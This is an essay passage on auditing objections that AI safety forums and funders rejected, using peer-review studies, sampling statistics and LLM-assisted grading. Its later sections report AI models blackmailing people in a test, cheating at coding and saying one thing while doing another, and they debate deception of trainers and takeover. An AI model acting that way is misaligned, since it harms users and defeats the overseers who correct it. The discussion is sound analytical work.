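Loosemore's claim about context looks premature in this sense. In 2014 nobody could explain step by step how a program would gain a sensible understanding of what people mean, and most of his readers pictured programmers writing down a goal. GPT-4 later supplied evidence for his claim, as Hershey and Chase's experiment had for Avery's claim that genes are made of DNA. Karnofsky's idea of a general system that only gives advice was in a similar position until chatbots arrived.

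The objections to the field's plans don't fit Stent's account. Hoffman needed only ordinary reasoning about how rivals behave, and Dai relied on the record of philosophy, which everybody knew. Shah's point about the twitching robot takes a few lines, and people accepted the logic but kept the belief it undermined. Hanson's objection partly fits, because economists already accepted the knowledge he relied on but his opponents didn't think it applied to minds.

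Stent thought people could recognise a premature claim at the time. His two examples of claims that were premature in 1972 were memory transfer, in which an extract from a trained animal passes its memories to an untrained one, and extrasensory perception. Half a century later, neither is part of accepted science, so recognising that a claim is premature gives no reason to think it is true. According to the description of Hook's *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later book of responses to Stent, he thought scientists were right to ignore premature claims because false leads would otherwise overwhelm them.

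Michael Polanyi defended this policy even though it had harmed him. Around 1915 he published a theory of how gases stick to solids, with strong experimental evidence. It conflicted with the new electrical picture of matter, and leading scientists found it so ridiculous that he thought he would have lost his career if he had kept defending it. Others rediscovered the theory in the 1950s. Stent quotes Polanyi's view that the rejection was unavoidable, because scientists need a shared picture of nature and must presume that evidence against it is wrong.

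Zuckerman and Lederberg held, against Stent, that people can recognise prematurity only in retrospect. The disagreement is partly about words. A reader in 2014 could see that Loosemore's claim did not connect to anything that worked, but not that it would turn out to be right. On Stent's account, it was reasonable to set the claim aside until language models began to supply the missing steps.

### What readers could have seen at the time

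When an objection was new, nobody could know which technology would win or how many years a concession would take. Readers could see how broad the objection was, whether it came with a rival mechanism, and how the critic behaved. Breadth helps somewhat in judging whether an objection is right. A rival mechanism helps little, since Hibbard and Marcus both had one and Shah didn't need one. Tone doesn't appear to help, because Yudkowsky was scornful about biological anchors and mostly right, while Karnofsky was polite and wrong about the default.

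Readers could also have looked at what the reply to an objection depended on. Replies based on distinctions that apply to any machine have lasted. For example, a system may be able to change its motives without wanting to, or know what people meant without caring.

Other replies depended on a guess about how people would build AI. Yudkowsky assumed that AI systems would stay too different to share what they learned. Bensinger assumed that a machine had to be given its goal before it understood language, and defenders of Cotra's dates assumed that her figure for algorithms was sound. All three guesses were reasonable but turned out to be wrong, and a careful reader could have marked each one to check again later.

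This pattern is more promising than anything about the critics, but it comes from half a dozen replies read in hindsight. It also doesn't cover Hoffman, whose argument got hardly any replies.

### A sample chosen by fame

A neglected paper is very unlikely to become a celebrated one, although famous cases make neglected truths look common. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) examined 450,000 scientific articles from 1980 and found only 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000, that other authors rarely cited for five years and then cited heavily over the next fifteen. Their method would miss a correct paper that nobody ever rediscovered, and citations measure attention rather than truth.

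Garfield's own work is an exception. Other researchers cited his 1980 paper describing delayed recognition only ten times in its first 25 years. Mir and Ausloos found that citations picked up in 2007, three years after Garfield had declared delayed recognition a myth.

Campanario collected accounts of resistance to discoveries that later won Nobel Prizes, including 24 laureates who had trouble with journal editors or referees. All of those discoveries were important because he chose them that way. The cases in the table have much the same selection problem. Suppose a forum rejects 200 objections, of which 20 are right. People later remember 40 percent of the right ones, because later events bring them to mind, and 2 percent of the wrong ones. They will remember eight right objections and about four wrong ones, and conclude that two thirds of rejected objections are right when the true figure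 is a tenth. If they also forget outsiders more easily, insiders will seem unusually perceptive. Sampling rejected objections without knowing how they turned out would avoid this problem.

A famous case can also be the wrong kind of evidence. Bolinska and Martin cite Arthur Eddington, whose eclipse observations in 1919 supported Einstein. Historians disagree about whether Eddington had good reasons for discarding some of his data. If he would have backed Einstein whatever he measured, historians can't use the episode to learn how scientists weigh evidence. Likewise, if people would have ignored any criticism of OpenAI in 2017, however good, Hoffman's case is not evidence of which qualities make an objection persuasive.

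With only nine cases, a feature could also separate the accepted objections from the failed ones by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each case had the feature, there would be about a 4 percent chance that it matched the split, or its exact reverse, with at most one exception. Someone who tried ten such features would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one that fit this well.

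Many of the people who judged these cases had a stake in the result. Yudkowsky thinks events favoured his own position, Habryka runs the forum that rejected Dai, and Ngo used to work at OpenAI. Admissions against the speaker's own interest, such as Hibbard's about his own design and Karnofsky's about tools, deserve more weight. But the speakers still chose what to admit, and critics who never revisited their failed objections made no such admissions.

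## How a field could audit the objections it rejected

To find out how often AI safety forums and funders rejected good objections, someone would have to randomly sample everything they rejected. Nobody seems to have done this. But journals and conferences keep lists of the papers they reject, and researchers have tracked what happened to thousands of them.

### What journals and conferences missed

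Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) traced 1,008 manuscripts that researchers had sent to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* or *The Lancet* about ten years earlier. The three journals published 62 of them. Other journals published 757, and the remaining 189 either changed radically or disappeared. Papers that reviewers had rated more highly generally received more citations. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, one of them twice. At least one journal had turned down 12 of the top 15 without sending them to reviewers.

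The result about the top 14, which Siler called shocking, is less surprising given how much the journals rejected. They took fewer than 8 percent of the papers that ended up in print somewhere. A lottery accepting the same number of those papers would have picked about one of the top 14 on average, and would have missed all of them about a third of the time. Of all the manuscripts, 77 percent were rejected without review by at least one journal, compared with 80 percent of the top 15. So there is little sign that editors singled out future successes for rejection, but they don't seem to have been any better than a lottery at picking them out.

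*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, which compares many journals, gives more support to their decisions to reject. It reports that manuscripts rejected by one journal and published by another received on average only 40.3 percent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that published them.

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has tested its reviewing more directly by giving the same papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, they disagreed on 23 percent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35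 percent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted, and a paper rejected by one had a 14.9 percent chance of being accepted by the other. At ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, *The Review Lottery* (2026) found no significant trend in reviewers' agreement between 2017 and 2025.

About one rejection in seven would therefore become an acceptance if equally qualified people reviewed the paper again. That isn't an error rate, because nothing shows that the second committee was right. The organisers also showed the people in charge of each committee what the other had written about the papers they disagreed on. Of the answers they got, 48 percent said the paper was borderline, 45 percent stood by the original decision, and 7 percent said the other committee had been right. That last figure suggests that an audit should use judges who weren't involved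 in the original decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence checked seven years later how the papers submitted in 2014 had fared. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, and a weak one (0.22) among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

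Examples like that are easy to collect. *Position* (2025), which proposes that machine-learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques, notes that the same 2014 conference rejected knowledge distillation, now a standard way to train a small network to imitate a large one. *ReviewGuard* (2026) has a similar list of rejected papers that were later much cited, but it warns that later citations don't establish that the original reviews were mistaken. The authors may have added missing experiments that a reviewer asked for.

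Some papers take much longer to find readers. Glänzel and Garfield found very few of them, but they had to choose how long a paper must lie ignored and how many citations it must then attract. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues avoided such cut-offs in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015). They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year before the peak, they divided the shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then added up the results to get B. Suppose a paper gets no citations until ten years after publication, when it gets 20. The line rises by 2 a year, the shortfalls are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, and B is 90. If citations had climbed steadily from 0 to 20, B would be 0.

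Ke and colleagues studied 22 million papers and found that delayed recognition varies by degree, with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and "sleeping" ones. About 80 percent of the thousand most extreme cases got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. An audit done only once, or only by insiders, would probably miss many objections that are recognized late.

The same method would work for LessWrong or a grant-maker: follow a whole group of rejects forward in time instead of starting from the famous ones. The rates above don't carry over, though. A scientist can send a rejected paper to another journal, as Krebs did, but someone whose forum comment is buried usually has nowhere else to take it. A comment can also get a low score without anybody having decided to reject it.

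### Building the archive and the scoring sheet

The auditors would begin by listing every objection within set limits, such as all posts and comments from 2006 to 2020 that dispute the early argument's timing or any of its five premises. The list has to include texts that nobody answered, texts their authors deleted (where a copy survives), and messages from SL4. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) shows why this matters. Of 24,900 papers that ICLR rejected, 71.2 percent never turned up again in any index, and the rest looked statistically much like accepted papers. Someone who studied only the papers that did turn up, less than a third of those rejected, would conclude that reviewers can hardly tell good work from bad.

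The auditors should use scores from old copies of the site where available, because readers can still vote on old posts and may do so after events have proved a post right.

Next the auditors draw a random sample from each of several karma bands, say below zero, zero to five, and somewhat below the typical score for the year. They sample by band so that they include some heavily downvoted texts, even if there are few. If they take half of a small band and a twentieth of a large one, they have to weight the results accordingly. They also draw a control group of well-received posts from the same years on the same premises.

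Somebody who will not do any scoring then splits each text into separate dated claims and removes the author's name, the score and the replies. How finely the claims are divided matters. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the NeurIPS 2021 reviews into single claims, then sorted those claims into between 50 and 6,000 kinds. With 50 kinds, a claim in one review matched something in another review of the same paper 22 percent of the time, but it also matched something in a review of an unrelated paper 12 percent of the time, so many of the matches were accidental. With 6,000 kinds, there were hardly any matches. The gap between the two rates was widest with 100 kinds, at 16 percent against 6 percent. An audit of forum posts also has to choose how specific its claims should be, because almost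 any future would bear out "AI will develop in unexpected ways" and almost none would bear out a claim that names the company and the month.

The extractor also has to watch for texts that don't quite say what their authors thought. Rohin Shah has advised against reading too much into papers that safety researchers submitted to conferences, because reviewers objected to certain motives for the research. He had heard of a reviewer who called a paper technically solid but rejected it because he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence.

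Before scoring anything, the auditors write down what would count for and against each claim by asking which side each outcome would have surprised more. For old claims, these criteria can never be true predictions, because everyone involved knows how language models turned out. A partial remedy is to give the auditors a list of real and invented outcomes and ask which side each one would favour. For Karnofsky's claim about tools, the list might include the invented outcome "by 2025 most companies forbid AI to act without a person's approval" alongside what really happened. This would expose useless criteria that count every outcome on the list in favour of the same side.

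A supporter and an opponent of the original argument then score every claim separately. Of the claims that at least one of them credited, the audit should report the share that both credited. Their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of success, because if each credited 3 percent of objections at random, they would agree on 94 percent of cases while crediting almost none of the same ones. They should publish the claims that only one of them credited as disagreements, with reasons, rather than average the scores or argue until one gives in.

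After about five years, new scorers should repeat the exercise on the same archive. The objections in the previous section took 3 to 12 years to gain acceptance, so a single audit in 2026 would be too early for most objections from 2023.

### Six out of two hundred

Suppose the archive holds 2,000 low-scored objections. The auditors sample 200, taking the same share from each band, and find that 6 of them later proved partly right. That is 3 percent, which suggests about 60 such objections in the whole archive.

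With only six cases, chance could easily have produced a higher or lower figure. The usual textbook interval, 3 percent plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.6 to 5.4 percent, but it behaves badly when the count is small. If the auditors had found no cases at all, it would run from zero to zero, as if they had proved that none existed. A better formula comes from the statistician Edwin Wilson. With *p* for the share found, *n* for the sample size and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

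(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 6 out of 200, Wilson's formula gives a range of about 1.4 to 6.4 percent, or roughly 28 to 128 objections in the archive. For 0 out of 200, it gives an upper limit of 1.9 percent, so the archive might still contain up to 38. Wilson published the formula in 1927, but statisticians began citing it heavily only around 1999. The paper is tenth on Ke and colleagues' list of the most extreme sleeping beauties.

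The formula accounts for sampling error but not for scoring mistakes, which could easily be the larger problem. If the scorers wrongly credit 2 percent of the mistaken objections, that alone would produce about four of the six cases. If they also recognise only 80 percent of the sound ones, the best estimate of the true share is (3 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 1.3 percent, and the archive holds about 26 vindicated objections instead of 60. To measure their own error rate, the auditors could slip in decoys, such as old predictions that everyone agrees have failed, and count how many the scorers credit.

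### What the control group adds

Finding that 3 percent of rejected objections contained a claim that held up means little without a control group. The same scorers would also need to rate well-received posts, without knowing which texts were which. If 30 percent of those posts contained a claim that held up, the forum's votes separated good arguments from bad ones fairly well. If 4 percent did, the votes were close to worthless, and critics had no special grievance, because the forum was just as bad at choosing which posts to upvote. The control group also corrects for lenient scorers, since leniency would raise both figures.

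Small samples can detect only large differences. With 200 texts in each group, chance could easily explain a difference between 3 and 6 percent, but not one between 3 and 10 percent. Auditors should compare claims as well as texts, because a popular 10,000-word post makes more claims than a short hostile comment and so has more chances to get one right.

### Whether to read everything

If two people score each objection and each takes half an hour, the sample of 200 takes 200 hours. At $60 an hour that costs $12,000, or $24,000 with a control group of the same size. Scoring all 2,000 objections would cost $120,000. If the archive contains 60 good ones, each costs $2,000 to find. At the ends of the interval around that estimate, each would cost about $940 or $4,300.

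These sums are small compared with the money at stake in some of the decisions that the objections were about. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and $120,000 is 0.4 percent of that. A funder who expected a complete reading to improve the use of one such grant by half a percent should pay for it.

This overstates the case, though. By the time events have borne out an objection, the field has often learned the lesson elsewhere, as it learned about context from GPT-4 and not from Loosemore. If 50 of the 60 are now commonplace, each of the other ten, which could still change somebody's mind, costs $12,000. Those ten are also the hardest to recognise, because the scorers may not have accepted them yet.

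Reading the whole archive also produces many errors. If scorers catch 80 percent of 60 sound objections and wrongly credit 5 percent of the 1,940 others, they will list 145 objections, of which 48 are sound. Sampling first makes more sense. If only about 1 percent of the sampled objections are sound, and the share is much higher among popular posts, the forum can skip the rest of the archive.

### Letting language models do the reading

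A first reading of the rejected objections would now cost very little. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped to found OpenAI, collected the 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015 on the technology forum Hacker News, along with all their comments. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes how he asked ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking to research what had happened since each discussion, name the most prescient and most wrong comments, and grade individual users from A+ to F. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58. At that rate, reviewing 2,000 objections would cost about $125.

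It has obvious gaps as an audit, though Karpathy built it in about three hours because he found it interesting. The model had access to every user's name. It set the criteria for a correct prediction when it already had the outcomes, and no person checked a sample of its grades. It also selected comments that looked prescient, a task in which hindsight bias does the most harm.

Hiding the names might not help much either. Language models are trained on a great deal of LessWrong, so one may recognise a passage by Yudkowsky or Hanson as easily as a regular reader would, and connect it with later writing about who won the argument. A model made by OpenAI would also be an awkward choice as sole judge of Hoffman's claim that OpenAI made people less safe.

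*APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models agree with one another more than human committees do, which is reassuring only if they agree for good reasons. Cortes and Lawrence imagined two committees that both accept papers based on how many references they contain, and so agree perfectly but are both wrong. They argued that if judges are going to make errors anyway, inconsistent errors may be preferable, since the same kind of paper won't lose every time. If a single model judged every objection, it could reject those in an unfamiliar style every time.

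Even a fairly accurate model can distort the totals. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) reports that labels with more than 90 or 95 percent precision can still bias a statistical result enough to reverse it, and that a strong classifier's accuracy falls steadily as the language becomes more archaic. Forum posts from 2008 could pose a similar problem because they are full of words like "foom" and "Friendly" that have a special meaning.

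To fix this, it recommends having people label a random sample by hand and using their labels to correct the model's. Suppose the model credits 180 of the 2,000 objections, or 9 percent. In a random sample of 200, it credits 16, or 8 percent, while the human scorers credit 6, or 3 percent. The model's rate is about 5 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for the archive is 4 percent, or 80 objections. The auditors still have to score the 200 by hand, but if the model and the scorers tend to credit the same objections, the estimate is more precise than one based on the hand scores alone.

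Models may be more useful for narrower tasks than for verdicts. Liu and colleagues had one check the concrete criticisms in the NeurIPS reviews against the papers, and it found that the papers clearly refuted 18.2 percent of them. They used the final versions of the papers, so authors may have fixed some of those faults after the review. A similar check could show how many rejected objections were based on a misreading, without anyone needing to know how AI turned out. The same study found that only a third of reviewers' claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews of the same paper. If critics of AI risk arguments resemble reviewers, most points came from one person, and a point may never have come up again on a forum that buried that person's comment.

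### What existing reviews leave out

Around the end of each year, LessWrong users already review posts from the previous year, so they reviewed the posts of 2019 at the end of 2020. LessWrong's own description compares this to peer review. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of posts from 2024, says the site needs a way to check whether posts that excited people still make sense once the excitement has gone. Under the rules it sets out, a post needs two positive votes to reach the discussion stage and at least one written review to reach the final vote.

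These rules suit the review's main purpose, which *The 2023 LessWrong Review* describes as assembling a list of the best posts. They also keep the work manageable, since the first review covered 1,500 posts and the one for 2021 covered 4,250. But they give the review almost no chance of finding unpopular posts that were right, though it can find popular ones that were wrong. An overlooked post gets in only if two people remember it favorably. Comments, where many objections appear, don't qualify. Posts are also at most two years old when they are reviewed, and none of the critics in this history got a concession that soon.

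The review isn't ideal for catching popular mistakes either. One commenter on the announcement proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that readers loved but that turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Another replied that anyone could already make such a list by comparing the most upvoted posts with the review's results. A third noticed that writing the first review of a bad post helps it reach the final vote, so critics do better to wait until an admirer has reviewed it. The site does show a critical review next to a winning post if the review has at least 10 karma, a good feature that other forums could copy.

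The EA Forum Review of 2021 covered the forum's first decade, a much better span for this purpose. It was also meant to identify writing that deserved more attention. But it too started from nominations, so it depended on what people remembered.

Funders have tried prizes, including the Open Philanthropy contest whose organiser feared that judges would miss good points in an unfamiliar style. Prizes bring in new arguments and, unlike forums, pay critics for their time. But the funder's own panel usually judges the entries straight away, and nobody is responsible for going back to the losing ones. The entry in the 2022 criticism contest that warned about cryptocurrency money would have scored very well had it been judged ten weeks after its author posted it. Old contests are the easiest archive to start with, because the organisers have a complete list of dated entries and the entrants wanted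 people to read them.

Adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree design a study together, come closest to the scoring stage of an audit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people, worried and sceptical forecasters looked for questions whose answers would move one side towards the other. The two sides still disagreed widely at the end, but the two scorers in an audit need a shared list of such questions before they start. These projects cover only what participants think now, and a sceptic whose objection everybody ignored in 2010 is unlikely to be invited. 1a3orn's review of the foom debate did look at past arguments, but it had only one scorer and covered a famous book.

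### The post-mortem that people could not find

People in the community have also spent a lot of time on informal post-mortems. In 2025 Ben Hoffman, who had criticised the grant to OpenAI eight years earlier, complained on LessWrong that little had come of them. He thought the main effects of the movement Yudkowsky did much to popularise were OpenAI, which Yudkowsky considers a catastrophe, and funding for safety professionals, most of whom Yudkowsky considers dishonest. Hoffman said he had written extensively about how efforts go wrong in this way and had seen neither serious public engagement with his ideas nor a serious alternative.

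Oliver Habryka was sympathetic but annoyed. He said he had spent many hundreds of hours, perhaps more than a thousand, doing or calling for post-mortems of this kind, and had written tens of thousands of words on the subject in comments. He added that he had read Hoffman's work but had seen no sign that Hoffman had read his.

Hoffman answered that he was asking for a model that explains the problems and is then tested, which is different from complaining about them. Habryka said he had tried to do that too, but that most of that work was in comments and hard to extract. He could point to one full post, about how people in these communities sometimes go crazy. Hoffman had already read it and thought it was about deviance, whereas his own subject was corruption.

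Both men have a point, and their exchange is a good argument for a routine public record. Habryka's thousand hours are five times what the sample of 200 would take, yet an interested critic could not find the results. Other participants mentioned a post-mortem weekend at the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation that taught reasoning skills, but nobody could recall a public write-up of it. Hoffman was vague too. One person told him it wasn't clear which failures he meant or what he would count as an improvement, and he could have helped by specifying both in advance. An audit would measure how often a community rejected sound objections, not why, so it wouldn't give him the explanation he wants. But it would provide data for testing rival explanations. For example, a theory about corruption would be harder to defend if sound objections that threatened somebody's funding were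 rejected no more often than other sound objections.

### Arguments that make no early predictions

The audit works only if events can count for or against a claim while the answer still matters. Some critics say the central argument for AI risk doesn't meet this condition. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu aren't neutral, because they run Mechanize, a company they describe as having critics who say its work will destroy the world. Barnett had also argued earlier that GPT-4 counted against MIRI.

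The book argues that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with goals alien to ours, and will kill everyone in pursuit of them once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes testable claims about the weaker systems we have. They agree it would be unreasonable to demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence first. Their objection is that the book's theory can explain any behaviour. If a chatbot is friendly, the book's explanation is that its makers trained it to sound friendly, so this is hardly evidence about what it wants. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone. She might be, but without some specific evidence nobody should take the idea seriously.

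The comparison is weaker than it looks. We trust the colleague because we have long experience of people who bring cookies, and because nobody selected her from millions of candidates for looking generous. Developers do select models for looking helpful, and a model can correctly state what its user wants while doing something else, as o3 did. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that if the theory gives friendly behaviour the same probability as its rivals do, the friendly behaviour seen in this period can't count against the theory, but can't support it either.

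Yudkowsky and Soares claim some support for their theory of alien drives in an online appendix. They list cases such as a model that blackmailed people in a test, one that cheated at coding and one that called itself "MechaHitler", and say these look just like what the theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. Neither theory came with probabilities, so a scorer could do little more than record the disagreement. One reader on the EA Forum thought the whole question was a distraction, because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

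Other replies rejected the demand for data. One commenter argued that many of the relevant behaviours wouldn't appear, or would be easy to counter, until systems are very capable. He thought that if he could imagine a way for a model to deceive its trainers that current models can't carry out, that was a reason to worry about later ones. He added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in the laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial.

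This is a fair defence of reasoning about things that haven't happened yet. Such reasoning can still be audited, though, because its logic can be checked now. Shah needed no data to show that a twitching robot maximises some utility function. If a rejected objection identified a gap in an argument and people later agreed that the gap was there, that counts as a vindication like any other. The commenter's argument also shows only that deception is possible, whereas the book's claim is that disaster is close to certain. How likely a given kind of training is to produce a given motive is an empirical question.

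An argument with an untestable conclusion often has testable steps. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that there will be only one try at making powerful AI safe, because fixes that work on an AI too weak to escape must still work once it is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that AIs will pass through a long middle stage in which they are, like Microsoft, hard to control but unable to take over the world, and that people will correct mistakes during it. They point out that OpenAI made its models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by finding and patching problems. Nobody can observe the final step yet, but the two sides ought to expect different results on two things researchers can measure: how long the middle stage lasts, and whether a fix that worked on one generation of models still works on the next.

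Barnett had run into the problem of moving targets before. In 2023 he recalled a 2019 blog post by Shah and a co-author, which warned that a household robot told to clean a room might break things that nobody had thought to mention. If by 2029 somebody built a robot that cleaned well, broke nothing and let its owner switch it off, Barnett would take this as a sign that people had solved a substantial part of the problem. He predicted that many on LessWrong would say instead that this had never been the hard part.

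At least one participant in the discussion could show they had held their view all along. They produced an old comment warning that methods which stop today's systems from breaking vases might fail badly for a superintelligence, and could even make things worse by giving false comfort. Paul Christiano found forecasts he had written down and shared in autumn 2018, which included a 7.5 percent chance of transformative AI by 2028 from training on short tasks. He thought they had held up reasonably well, but admitted he had expected training on long tasks to matter sooner than it did. Auditors should ask for records like these, including private ones, because they help distinguish views people already held from views they adopted afterwards.

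If an argument is still in dispute, the auditors can ask its author now which results over the next few years would count against it. Some authors will name a few. One EA Forum user, replying to the essay about doom, offered bets of up to $10,000 against early dates for advanced AI or their supposed consequences, which serves the same purpose. Other authors may sincerely answer that nothing before superintelligence would count. The auditors should then record "no claim yet" instead of "wrong", and they should record the same if a chatbot later threatens somebody and the author wants to count it as a success.
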